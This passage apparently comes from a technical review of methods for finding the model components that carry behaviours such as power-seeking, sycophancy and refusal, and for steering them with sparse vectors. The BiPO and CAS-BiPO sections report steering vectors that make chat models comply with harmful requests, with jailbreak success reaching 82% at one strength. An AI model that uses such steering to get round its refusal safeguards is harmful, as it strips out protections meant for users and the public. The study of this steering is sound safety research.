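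Balancing one attribute can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to a correlated attribute. Their experiment retrained the model rather than steering it, but a vector trained on length-balanced pairs could go wrong in the same way. It is therefore sensible to measure several attributes of the steered model's text, as well as the margins.

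Using several datasets for one behaviour gives some protection against confounds nobody has thought of, because each dataset has its own accidental correlations. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Vectors from all seven types had the intended effect on average, but they often pointed in different directions, so at least some of them must contain something specific to the prompt type. Keeping only the dimensions that score well on every dataset would remove these prompt-specific parts. However, if two dimensions are interchangeable, a different one may score well on each dataset, and this filter may discard both.

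Preference pairs can produce well-separated activations in the model without isolating the behaviour. If every preferred answer is long and every rejected one short, length alone can separate the activations. Separation is a tempting measure of the pairs' quality because both Braun and colleagues and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) report that steering works better when the activations for the two kinds of response are well separated.

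### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under stated conditions, pairs that differ in several attributes determine a unique answer, even if nobody has labelled which attributes differ in each pair.

They describe each text by a list of numbers c, one per concept, such as its language or its tone. They assume that the model's hidden vector h is a linear function of this list:

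h = Ac

Each column of the matrix A is the direction in which h moves when one concept changes. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which has a good deal of evidence behind it but may not hold for every concept. Subtracting the hidden vectors of two texts gives

Δh = AΔc

and every concept that the texts share drops out. This is useful because a model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. Only the concepts that vary within pairs need independent directions.

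A sparse shift autoencoder encodes Δh as a list of numbers, then reconstructs it as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error, subject to a limit on the average number of non-zero entries in the list. In the theorem, this limit is the average number of concepts that change in a pair. That number is unknown in practice, so Joshi and colleagues choose the limit that gives the most consistent results across random seeds. They also limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of the count of non-zero entries, because the count is not differentiable.

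The theorem assumes that for each concept, some pairs leave it fixed, and that among those pairs every other concept changes at least once. With two concepts, behaviour and length, some pairs must differ only in behaviour and some only in length, while others may differ in both. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, so that exact cancellations have probability zero. The learned directions then match the true ones except for their order and scale.

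The proof has four steps:

1. The true directions rebuild every difference perfectly and stay within the limit. Any optimal solution must therefore rebuild every difference perfectly too.
2. Perfect rebuilding forces the learned directions to be combinations of the true ones, and each number in the code to be a combination of the true concept changes. Without the limit, any invertible combination would do.
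3. Mixing concepts makes the code less sparse. Let the behaviour change by a and the length by b, and let the code be (a + b, b) instead of (a, b). A pair that differs only in length then has two non-zero entries instead of one, and no other pair has fewer than before.
4. In general, one can match each entry of the code to a concept it contains, so the entry is non-zero whenever that concept changes. To stay within the limit, it must be zero whenever that concept is fixed. But every other concept changes in some pair that leaves this one fixed, so the entry can't contain any other concept.

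The third step depends on the continuity condition. Suppose both concepts always change by exactly 1, up or down, and that 60% of pairs change both while 40% change only one. The true code has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 non-zero entries on average. A code made of the sum and the difference of the two changes has one non-zero entry when both change and two when only one does, which averages 1.4, so the wrong code is sparser. Many behaviours come close to this case if pairs simply contrast their presence with their absence.

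### How well the method works

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final-layer hidden vector of the last token from Gemma-2-2B. They compared it with ordinary sparse autoencoders, including the ready-made Gemma Scope set for Gemma 2, and with a linear classifier trained with the concept labels. They scored each method by matching its code entries one-to-one with known concepts and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

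| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Correlated language changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

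The first three rows use pairs of single words, such as "king" and "queen", with roughly 100 to 200 pairs per dataset. The second row tests the theorem most directly, because a third of its pairs change gender, a third change language and a third change both. The method does well there, but so do the other methods. Its large advantage is in the third row, where some pairs go between English and French and others between English and German. The refusal row is most like the present problem. There, the method's lead of 0.01 is smaller than the variation between runs (0.04), and a classifier that uses labels does much better.

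The theorem also assumes that the code has exactly as many entries as there are varying concepts. That number is unknown for real text, so Joshi and colleagues used codes as long as the hidden vector. They report that scores fall substantially as the code grows beyond the number of concepts, although steering accuracy rises. In a test of generated text, they added the direction for gender to prompts about male-dominated professions. This direction needed less strength than the corresponding Gemma Scope direction to produce female pronouns.

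### What a single-behaviour dataset lacks

A typical preference dataset for power-seeking fails the diversity condition, because the researcher builds every pair to differ in power-seeking and so no pair holds it fixed. Suppose length changes in only some pairs. The code entry for power-seeking is already nonzero in every pair, so it can absorb any multiple of the length change without increasing the number of nonzero entries. This makes the learned direction for length ambiguous. The learned direction for power-seeking is still correct up to scale, because the pairs that differ only in power-seeking point along it.

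That exception disappears if length also changes in every pair, as it nearly always will between two freely written answers. The direction learned for the behaviour can then be a mixture of behaviour and length. Balancing doesn't remove this ambiguity. In the balanced set of 180 pairs, the average scores distinguish the two dimensions, but length still changes in every pair, so the theorem doesn't apply. To meet its conditions, the set would need some pairs matched in length, and others that share the behaviour but differ in length, tone or format. The second kind has no preferred response, so people building preference datasets have no reason to include it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice one can pair texts from a dataset at random, but random pairs are likely to differ in almost everything.

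Even with ideal pairs, the method would not identify a mediating set. It finds directions, and a direction can have non-zero entries in all of the model's dimensions. It also doesn't use the information about which response is preferred, so someone has to test each direction to see what it changes. The hidden vectors come from the final layer, after which the model does little except convert them into next-token probabilities. A concept's direction there may show the result of earlier computation without showing which components produced it. Finding those components requires intervening on them and measuring how the margin changes.

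## Scoring components one at a time and keeping the strongest

There are too many sets of components to test them all, so the simplest methods score each component separately and keep the k highest. Some methods score by observation, measuring how a component's activation differs between good and bad examples. Others intervene by changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output. Instead of preferences, some of these methods need correct answers or responses that the model wrote itself.

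### Counting how often a dimension is higher

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores single dimensions by observation, using a method called AUSteer. The method needs pairs of texts with the same prompt, one ending in a good response and the other in a bad one. In most of the paper's experiments "good" means correct, but in one it means preferred by people.

Let xᵢ⁺ be the activation of dimension i on the good text of a pair, and xᵢ⁻ its activation on the bad text. Over N pairs, AUSteer computes

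rᵢ⁺ = (number of pairs with xᵢ⁺ > xᵢ⁻) / N

rᵢ⁻ = (number of pairs with xᵢ⁺ < xᵢ⁻) / N

sᵢ = max(rᵢ⁺, rᵢ⁻)

and keeps the dimensions with the highest sᵢ. If a dimension is higher on the power-seeking answer in 90 of 100 pairs, its score is 0.9. The count ignores how large the differences are. This makes scores comparable across layers, since activations tend to grow with depth.

AUSteer steers by multiplying each chosen activation by 1 + αrᵢ⁺ if the dimension is usually higher on good texts, and by 1 − αrᵢ⁻ otherwise. Multiplying adapts the edit to the input, but it moves negative activations in the wrong direction. Suppose a dimension is always −1 on good texts and −2 on bad ones. Its score is 1, so with α = 1 AUSteer doubles it. An activation of −1.5 then becomes −3, which is further from the good value of −1.

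The experiment that motivates the method uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Without steering, the model answers 70.52% of the questions correctly. Feng and colleagues took one attention head in layer 27 and applied two existing methods that change all 128 dimensions of its output, which raised accuracy to 71.56% and 73.70%. They then steered every fourth dimension on its own. Some lowered accuracy, but dimension 84 alone raised it to 74.53%. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

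They seem to have chosen the winning dimension on the same questions they used to report its accuracy. The unsteered 70.52% is the model's score on the full test set of 3,270 questions, and dimension 84 is the best of the 32 they tried. Its lead over the better whole-head method is 0.83 points, or 27 questions, which is about one standard error. The best of 32 equally useful dimensions could lead by that much through luck. Luck is less likely to explain the four-point gain over the unsteered model.

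That gain could come from a general push towards yes rather than a better understanding of the questions. On an example question whose answer is yes, steering dimension 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. A general push towards yes would raise accuracy on the whole set if the unsteered model answers no too often.

The broader results don't depend on this one dimension. With at most 100 dimensions, AUSteer averaged 61.34% over five reasoning and mathematics tasks on the same model, compared with 59.49% for the best whole-head method and 56.01% without steering. Choosing k and α on only 100 validation examples still gave 61.03%, so tuning on the test questions can't explain most of the lead. In the experiment with human preferences, a judge model preferred the steered response more often than the unsteered one, by 22 percentage points for AUSteer and 13.5 for the whole-head method.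 But each figure comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of up to 7 points.

### Why consistency is only a correlation

On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, choosing dimensions by consistency gave an average accuracy of 83.96%. Choosing them by the size of the activation difference gave 83.12%, and choosing at random gave 79.08%, slightly above the unsteered 78.21%. Consistent dimensions are evidently better to steer than random ones. Feng and colleagues go further and argue that consistency measures a causal effect. When dimension i changes by mᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻, the model's output scores change by approximately

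(∂o/∂xᵢ) · mᵢ

where o stands for the output scores. If mᵢ has the same sign on nearly every pair, they conclude, the dimension has a stable effect on the output.

The approximation is sound, but AUSteer measures only mᵢ, not the derivative. Suppose three dimensions are each higher by 1 on the good text of every pair, and the derivatives of the preference margin with respect to them are 2, 0 and −2. All three score 1, but raising the first promotes the behaviour, raising the second has no effect, and raising the third reduces it.

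Dimensions with a derivative near zero are likely to be common, because the activations are recorded after the model has processed the response. After a power-seeking answer, some dimensions may encode that the text is power-seeking without helping to produce such text. Others may encode the answer's length. If the power-seeking answer is the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs, a dimension that tracks length perfectly scores 0.9 and outranks a noisy true mediator that scores 0.8.

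Chance is a much smaller problem than confounding. Across Doan and colleagues' 642 power-seeking pairs, an unrelated dimension would be higher on the preferred response about half the time, and probably none of 4,096 such dimensions would reach 60%. That many pairs also seems to be enough, since AUSteer did about as well with 300 to 500 pairs as with 1,000.

An older method of choosing attention heads, used in inference-time intervention, has the same weakness. It trains a linear classifier, or probe, on each head's activation at the last token of a prompt and response, then ranks the heads by how accurately their probes distinguish the two kinds of response on held-out examples. A head whose activation predicts the behaviour perfectly may still have no influence on it. With small datasets, many heads are also bound to tie. Fifty pairs give 100 texts, and if a fifth of them are used for validation,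 accuracy is measured on only 20 texts and changes in steps of 5 percentage points.

### Patching attention heads

Generative causal mediation, the method of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, scores each head by intervention, using the kind of patching described earlier for verse and prose. The patching is done for every head and every pair. The researcher then steers the highest-scoring k% of heads together.

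The score is a preference margin, although no person states a preference. The model writes both responses, and a judge model checks that the target behaviour is present in one and absent from the other. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues built 50 pairs for each of three tasks. The two prompts in a pair differ in a single word:

- For refusal, the model receives instructions to plant a flower or to plant a bomb. Steering should make it refuse the harmless request.
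- For sycophancy, the user asks for a critique of a haiku and professes to love it or to hate it. Steering should make the model as critical as it is when the user hates the poem.
- For style, the system instruction asks for prose or for verse.

They ran all three tasks on SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. A steered answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the behaviour, fluency and relevance to the question.

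Patching every head separately is slow, so they also tested a shortcut called attribution patching. Let z be a head's activation on the prose prompt and z′ its activation on the verse prompt. The effect of replacing z with z′ is approximately

∇z (margin) · (z′ − z)

which is the gradient of the margin multiplied by the change. (Their formula has the difference the other way round, which would reverse the sign.) If a head has two dimensions that change by 2 and 1, and the margin's gradient is (0.5, −0.2), its estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all heads at once. In many cases the estimates correlate strongly with the true effects, but less so in the first and last layers.

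The sum also has a separate term for each dimension, here 1.0 and −0.2. Attribution patching can therefore score single dimensions without extra computation, and it includes the derivative that AUSteer leaves out.

### How well causal scores choose heads

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the chosen heads with ten strengths and twelve values of k, and averaged the success rates over all 120 combinations. Across all tasks, models and ways of steering, activation patching and attribution patching both averaged 0.40, compared with 0.34 for probes and 0.27 for random heads. These averages probably understate the differences at small k, because one of the twelve values of k includes every head, so the selection method can't matter there.

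Whether patching or probes pick the better heads depends on how one steers. For verse on SOLAR, adding the average difference between verse and prose activations succeeded at a rate of 0.46 on heads chosen by patching and 0.15 on heads chosen by probes. Overwriting each head's activation with its average on verse prompts instead gave rates of 0.13 and 0.33. Overwriting also worked better on the heads chosen by probes for verse on Qwen (0.45 against 0.20) and for sycophancy on SOLAR (0.61 against 0.46). A causal score predicts the effect of the intervention that produced it, and a different intervention on the same heads can have a different effect. The results for overwriting are still a little surprising, since overwriting resembles patching more than adding does. But patching inserts one head's value from a matching prompt, while this kind of steering inserts scaled averages in many heads.

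The statistical tests gave similar results. For each way of steering, they made 18 comparisons of the causal scores with probes and with random selection, across tasks and models. At least one causal score did significantly better in 17 of the 18 when adding the difference, 14 when overwriting, and 8 when using a trained edit. This way of counting favours the causal scores, however, because only one of the three has to win.

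The remaining causal score measures the effect of setting a head's output to zero instead of patching it. It averaged 0.26, slightly worse than choosing at random. This may be because removing a head has little effect when another head can take over. The measurement also gives higher scores to heads whose removal makes the original answer less likely, and those heads can't necessarily produce the new answer.

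On the sycophancy task, steering a random 3% of heads was enough for complete success on the prompts used to build the vector, so careful selection was unnecessary. On some other combinations of model and task, steering every head worked as well as steering a few. Successful steering therefore doesn't confirm that the selected heads mediate the behaviour. Success also fell on new datasets, to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse.

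Patching is hard to apply to power-seeking because an ordinary preference pair has only one prompt, and patching needs a second to supply the replacement activation. The researcher could write an instruction that induces power-seeking, but the method might then find heads that read the instruction, and these may play no part when the model seeks power without being told to. Alternatively, the researcher can replace z′ − z with an existing steering vector v, so that the score of dimension i is gᵢvᵢ, its gradient times its entry in the vector. Given v, this score requires only the margin. It leads to a method of pruning refusal vectors, which belongs with the tests of proposed mediators.

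### Why the best individual scores can make a poor set

Even exact scores for single components can lead to a bad selection. Suppose the margin equals max(h₁, h₂) + 0.8h₃, all three activations are 0, and we may raise two of them by 1. Raising h₁ or h₂ alone increases the margin by 1, and raising h₃ alone increases it by 0.8. Keeping the two highest scores therefore selects h₁ and h₂, but raising both increases the margin by only 1. Raising h₃ and either of the others would increase it by 1.8.

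Components can also strengthen each other's effects. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a network copies activation a₁ into a₂ and a₃, then outputs the product a₂a₃. When a₁ is 1, the output is 1. Raising a₁ by 1 makes both copies 2 and the output 4, a gain of 3. Raising only a₂ by 3 makes the output 4 × 1 = 4, also a gain of 3. Doing both makes the output 5 × 2 = 10, a gain of 9, which is more than the 6 from adding the separate gains.

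A gradient at the starting point estimates the separate gains as 2 and 3, for a total of 5. If we raise a₂ first and then recompute the gradient, the estimate for a₁ rises to 5, because the copy in a₃ multiplies a larger number. The total becomes 8, which is closer to the true gain of 9.

### Re-estimating the scores as the set changes

Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), the method that Ernst and colleagues propose, repeats this correction many times. It works on the individual dimensions of attention heads' outputs, which they call neurons, in all layers at once. Its evidence is correct answers, not preferences. For each task they compare prompts that contain ten solved examples with prompts that contain none. The procedure is:

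1. Compute each neuron's average activation on both kinds of prompt and take the difference.
2. On prompts without examples, multiply this difference by the gradient of the correct answer's output score. Keep the n neurons with the highest products.
3. With these n interventions in place, recompute the gradient. Adjust how strongly to push each neuron, and let neurons enter or leave as long as no more than n remain. Repeat for up to 50 steps.

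Step 2 is close to attribution patching, except that it adds an average difference instead of replacing an activation. It also modifies the gradient to reduce instability, for example by treating the factor that normalises a layer's input as a constant. The researchers run step 3 from ten slightly different starting points because re-estimation can get stuck. If two activations multiply each other and both are zero, neither gradient shows any effect, so the method would never select them without random variation in the starting point.

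The experiments covered 12 tasks on three models. Half the tasks are abstractive, such as naming a country's capital, and half are extractive, such as picking the fruit from three words. The table shows the average accuracy with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Tasks and model | Unsteered | 64 neurons ranked once | 64 neurons from DSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
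| Abstractive, Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Abstractive, Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Extractive, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Extractive, Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Extractive, Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Sixty-four neurons are fewer than 0.1% of the candidates in any of these models, and on many tasks between 4 and 32 were enough. DSI is clearly better than ranking once, but some of the gain may come from better strengths rather than better neurons, because DSI tunes a strength for each neuron while the ranked neurons share one. The choice of neurons does change, since a substantial fraction of DSI's final set is absent from the initial ranking. The ranking needed correcting because its estimates can be wrong. When the researchers tested the 16 neurons with the highest estimates on an English-to-French task, raising some of them lowered the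 correct answer's score.

Ernst and colleagues also report that the modified gradient consistently helps. But at 64 neurons, ranking with the ordinary gradient did better in three of the six rows, so most of the improvement there comes from the refinement.

Refinement helps less as the set grows. When the number of neurons equals the width of the residual stream (2,560 to 4,096), a single ranking reaches 0.80 to 0.88 on the six averages, and DSI reaches 0.89 to 0.99. Small sets also work better when spread over several layers, while a single layer can be enough for sets of 64 or more neurons. A search confined to one layer, as in the definition of the mediating set, may therefore need more dimensions than a search over the whole model.

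DSI also steered free text towards several hundred concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2. Even with 64 neurons, it did about as well as earlier methods that change the whole residual stream. For the larger model, the researchers examined 150 concepts that DSI had steered successfully, each with its own set of 256 neurons. They found that 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the sets. On average, these shared neurons made up at least a quarter of a set. They presumably help to express any concept in text. They transmit the effect of steering, so they belong in a mediating set as Doan and colleagues define it, but labelling them as neurons for one particular concept would be a mistake.

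The procedure does not require correct answers. One could replace the correct answer's score with the preference margin, and Ernst and colleagues suggest preference-based objectives for future work.

### Choosing components that cover different examples

DSI adds up evidence over many prompts, while *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) keeps the prompts separate when choosing components. Each candidate is a place in the model, usually an attention head, with a direction in which to push it. For every prompt, the researcher specifies how much some output quantity should change. That quantity can be a preference margin, such as the right name's score minus the wrong name's score in a name-completion task. A gradient then estimates how much pushing each candidate would change the quantity on each prompt.

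Suppose we want to raise the margin by 1 on each of two prompts and may choose two of three candidates. Their estimated effects are:

- A: 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.3 on the second
- B: 0.8 and 0.2
- C: 0.1 and 0.8

Ranking by average effect selects A and B, which both help mainly with the first prompt. Together they could reach the target on both prompts, but only with strengths of 10 and −10, which are too large for a first-order estimate to be useful.

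Driver-OMP is a version of orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method for approximating a target with a few vectors from a given set. It starts with A, which best matches the desired change (1, 1), and gives it the best-fitting strength, 1.33. This produces (1.2, 0.4) and leaves a remainder of (−0.2, 0.6). C matches that remainder much better than B does, so the method adds C and fits both strengths again. The new strengths, 1.01 for A and 0.87 for C, meet the target exactly to first order.

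Coverage-Driver instead gives credit for progress on each prompt up to the amount requested, so further progress on a prompt that is already covered adds nothing. A scores highest, with 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. After that, B can add only 0.1 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second, while C can add 0.1 and 0.7, so this method also selects A and C. If the only restriction is the number of candidates, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible estimated coverage. The guarantee does not apply to the model's behaviour after steering.

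Neither method is guaranteed to identify the true components. Orthogonal matching pursuit provably recovers them only when the candidates' effects are sufficiently dissimilar, a requirement similar to the irrepresentable condition for the lasso. Zhang notes that effects in a transformer are typically redundant and highly correlated, and uses the method only to propose sets of components to test.

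Both methods work on the prompts used to choose and fit the components. The score is the size of the remaining error divided by the size of the requested change, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. With at most eight components on the name-completion task, Driver-OMP scored 0.20, Coverage-Driver 0.29, simple ranking 0.24 and random selection 0.75. On science and engineering exam questions, the scores were 0.18, 0.06, 0.22 and 1.17, in the same order. A slower greedy search that evaluates interventions on the model itself did best on both tasks, scoring 0.15 and 0.02.

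The result is different on new prompts. Zhang tested two kinds of direction, and each cell of the table gives the remaining error for both. The first number is for the difference in activations within the test pair itself. The second is for the average difference over the training pairs, which is what ordinary steering uses.

| Task | Driver-OMP | Coverage-Driver | Simple ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
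| Humanities questions | 0.50 / 1.01 | 0.19 / 1.01 | 0.19 / 1.01 |
| Science and engineering questions | 0.50 / 1.02 | 0.17 / 1.03 | 0.17 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | 0.45 / 0.77 | 0.17 / 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.74 |
| Refusal | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.78 |

Simple ranking does as well as Coverage-Driver, and Driver-OMP is worse than both. Driver-OMP has probably overfitted, since each run has only eight to twelve training examples. The choice of direction matters far more than the choice of method, except for refusal, where nothing works well. The average direction achieves nothing on the exam questions, understandably, because each pair swaps the correct option with a randomly chosen wrong one, so the pairs have little in common to average. Sentiment is closer to power-seeking in this respect, and the average direction makes some progress on it.

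In a separate experiment on the exam questions, most of the intervention's success on new questions after refitting doesn't depend on which places Driver-OMP selected. Keeping those places but refitting the strengths, with the new targets and the new pairs' own directions, recovers about 99% of the desired change, while random places recover about 75% after the same refitting. Without refitting, recovery falls to between 2% and 4% for both sets of places.

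Zhang's method can also penalise predicted changes on unrelated prompts, but the exam-question and refusal experiments did not use this penalty. Side effects are one part of Zhang's six-part evaluation, which applies to any proposed set of components.

### Which method to use

With ordinary preference pairs and a given steering vector, the gradient score gᵢvᵢ is the natural starting point. It uses the preference margin directly, includes the derivative, and takes little compute for all 4,096 dimensions. It is still an estimate, so the researcher should run the actual interventions on the highest-ranked dimensions, and on some low-ranked ones to find any that the estimate ranked too low. Counting consistency requires only activations, so it is useful when gradients take too much compute. It works best as a first filter, on pairs balanced for length and format.

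Activation patching is computationally feasible if suitable pairs of prompts exist and the candidates are attention heads, and it avoids the approximation that attribution patching makes. But attribution patching chose heads equally well on average, so it makes sense to use activation patching only on the heads near the cut-off and those in the first and last layers. The test should use the same kind of intervention as the eventual steering, because the results for verse reversed when the intervention changed.

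Joint refinement is most valuable when the set must be very small, because each redundant component then takes up a large share of the set. The target set in CAS-BiPO is much larger, at roughly 410 to 1,230 dimensions. Simple ranking may lose less at that size, since Ernst and colleagues found a narrower gap for large sets. It is also a baseline that any learned mask ought to beat. Coverage-Driver is worth trying when a few prompts dominate the average score, provided the researcher compares it with simple ranking on new prompts.

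## Learning a mask together with the steering vector

Ranking methods score dimensions first, then decide how strongly to steer them. CAS-BiPO learns both at once, using a mask that determines how much of each entry of the steering vector is applied to the model. The vector comes from BiPO, which has no mask.

### BiPO and why its vectors are dense

Cao and colleagues developed BiPO because steering vectors made by subtraction often had little effect on free text. The chat version of Llama-2-7B still answered none of their malicious test questions when they added such vectors, but it answered 73% with BiPO's vector.

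Let G(v) be the gain in the preference margin when v is added to the hidden state:

G(v) = log [π(r⁺ | q, v) / π(r⁺ | q)] − log [π(r⁻ | q, v) / π(r⁻ | q)]

BiPO adjusts v to minimise the average of

−log σ(sβG(sv))

over the training pairs. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), β is 0.1, and s is a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, drawn afresh for each batch of four pairs. The loss comes from direct preference optimization, a method for fine-tuning a whole model, but here only v changes. In the earlier example, where steering raised the margin by 6, the loss with s = +1 falls from 0.69 to 0.44. A gain of 30 would bring it down to 0.05, so further gains matter less and less.

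The sign s makes the vector work in both directions. The loss falls if adding v favours the preferred response when s is +1, and if subtracting v favours the rejected response when s is −1. Without the s = −1 case, training could produce a vector that raises the margin by 6 when added and by 2 when subtracted. For small edits the sign makes no difference, because G(sv) is then approximately s times g·v, and the two signs cancel.

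BiPO starts from v = 0, where the gradient of the loss is −(β/2)g for either sign, and g is the gradient of the margin. Since g is almost never exactly zero in any dimension, the first update changes nearly all of them. Cao and colleagues use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each dimension's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a dimension with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. AdamW also shrinks every entry by the same small proportion at each step, which doesn't make any of them zero.

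A dense vector isn't necessarily harmful. Cao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on 30 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with each of four BiPO vectors at α = 1 or −1. A sparse vector could hardly do less damage on this test at these strengths.

### How CAS-BiPO adds the mask

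CAS-BiPO starts from a random vector v of length 1 and a random mask m, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Multiply the vector and the mask entry by entry, and scale the result: δ = α(m⊙v). For example, if v = (0.6, −0.8), m = (1, 0.25) and α = 2, the edit is (1.2, −0.4).
2. Draw a preference pair and a random sign s, and compute BiPO's loss with the masked edit in place of v.
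3. Measure the current sparsity ρ, the share of mask entries that are close to zero. Compare it with the target sparsity τ and set the weight of the penalty to λ = λ₀e^(γ(τ − ρ)).
4. Add the sparsity term sλ‖m‖₁, where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries.
5. Update v and m by gradient descent, then rescale v to length 1.

Doan and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.0001 and γ to 5. With a target sparsity of 80% and a current sparsity of 30%, λ is about 12 times λ₀. It equals λ₀ at the target and is smaller beyond it. This is intended to increase the penalty when the mask is too dense and reduce it when the mask is too sparse.

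After training, a threshold turns each mask entry into 0 or 1. This also changes the edit in the dimensions it keeps. In the two-dimensional example, a threshold of 0.2 keeps both dimensions and raises the second mask entry from 0.25 to 1. The edit becomes (1.2, −1.6), which is four times as large in the second dimension as in training. Doan and colleagues do not give the threshold they used.

CAS-BiPO and BiPO also differ in whether they limit the size of the edit, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. CAS-BiPO's edit can't be longer than α, because v has length 1 and no mask entry exceeds 1. BiPO doesn't limit the length of its vector, so the same α may produce edits of different sizes in the two methods.

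### Steering results

Doan and colleagues tested four behaviours on two chat models, using the layers that earlier work had found best for dense vectors. They trained each vector for 100 passes through the data with three random seeds. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers from 1 to 4 for three of the behaviours and classified jailbreaking answers by whether they gave detailed harmful content. The table shows the results at α = 2. The last column gives CAS-BiPO's results for target sparsities of 70%, 80% and 90%.

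| Behaviour | Model and layer | Training and test examples | BiPO | CAS-BiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Llama-2-7B, 15 | 642 and 200 | 2.94 | 2.86, 2.87, 2.87 |
| Hallucination | Llama-2-7B, 15 | 700 and 200 | 3.84 | 3.77, 3.73, 3.74 |
| Wealth-seeking | Mistral-7B, 13 | 623 and 200 | 3.98 | 3.96, 3.96, 3.96 |
| Jailbreak success | Mistral-7B, 13 | 320 and 100 | 0% | 2.3%, 2.3%, 1.7% |

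Doan and colleagues conclude that the sparse vectors retain 97% to 99% of BiPO's effectiveness on the three rated behaviours. They divide the sparse vectors' score by BiPO's, which overstates retention because the scale starts at 1 and the unsteered model already scores above that. A second set of power-seeking scores, which match those of a smaller judge model, allows a rough correction. In this set, BiPO scores 1.79 at α = −1, 2.16 at α = 1 and 2.90 at α = 2. If the unsteered model scores about 2, BiPO adds 0.9 at α = 2, and the sparse vectors fall short of BiPO by 0.05 to 0.08. On that assumption, they retain between 91% and 94% of the effect, which is still a good result. The shortfall is small but statistically significant for all three behaviours, although the paper describes the methods as statistically equivalent at positive strengths.

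The masked vectors suppress behaviours better than BiPO's vectors do. At α = −2 they reduce the power-seeking score to between 1.51 and 1.56, compared with 1.75 for BiPO, and the wealth-seeking score to between 1.12 and 1.14, compared with 1.40. From α = −2 to α = 2, the power-seeking score rises by 1.26 to 1.34 points with a masked vector and by 1.15 with BiPO's. Doan and colleagues suggest that dense vectors cause spurious activations that interfere with suppression. The fixed length of v or the random starting point could also explain the difference. Training a vector of length 1 without a mask would separate these explanations.

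The jailbreaking results are harder to interpret. At α = 1, 82% of attacks succeed with BiPO and 49% with CAS-BiPO, but at α = 2 almost none succeed. Doan and colleagues present this as a defence that improves as α increases. But in the original BiPO experiments, adding the jailbreaking vector made the model comply with harmful requests. If the sign is the same here, α = 1 may produce compliance, and α = 2 may disrupt the text so badly that it contains nothing harmful. A fluency score would help settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

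Answer length may also be a confound in this task. Cao and colleagues paired each detailed harmful answer with stock refusals such as "Sorry, I can't accommodate your request". Their data split has the same sizes as Doan and colleagues' split, and if the pairs are also the same, the mask could easily have included dimensions that promote long answers.

The CAS-BiPO experiments also did not measure performance on other tasks. The main practical argument for a sparse vector is that it should harm this performance less, and that remains untested for CAS-BiPO.

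### The penalty and the sparsity it produces

As printed, the sparsity term is +λ‖m‖₁ when s is +1 and −λ‖m‖₁ when s is −1. The two signs are equally likely and λ doesn't depend on s, so the term averages zero, and its pushes towards and away from sparsity cancel over many steps. Doan and colleagues explain the sign as promoting sparsity for the target behaviour and discouraging it for the opposite one, but both cases train the same mask.

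The preference loss doesn't push the mask toward sparsity. To first order, the gain in the margin is α times the sum of gᵢmᵢvᵢ. If vᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ, raising mᵢ always increases the gain. The best edit is therefore dense, with a mask of ones and v pointing along g.

The masks nevertheless became fairly sparse. For power-seeking, Doan and colleagues report these figures:

| Method | Target sparsity | Sparsity reached | Preference score | Loss |
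|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | none | 35% | 0.824 | 0.472 |
| Fixed penalty | none | 67% | 0.768 | 0.527 |
| Adaptive penalty | 70% | 66% | 0.891 | 0.413 |
| Adaptive penalty | 80% | 68% | 0.887 | 0.418 |
| Adaptive penalty | 90% | 68% | 0.885 | 0.421 |

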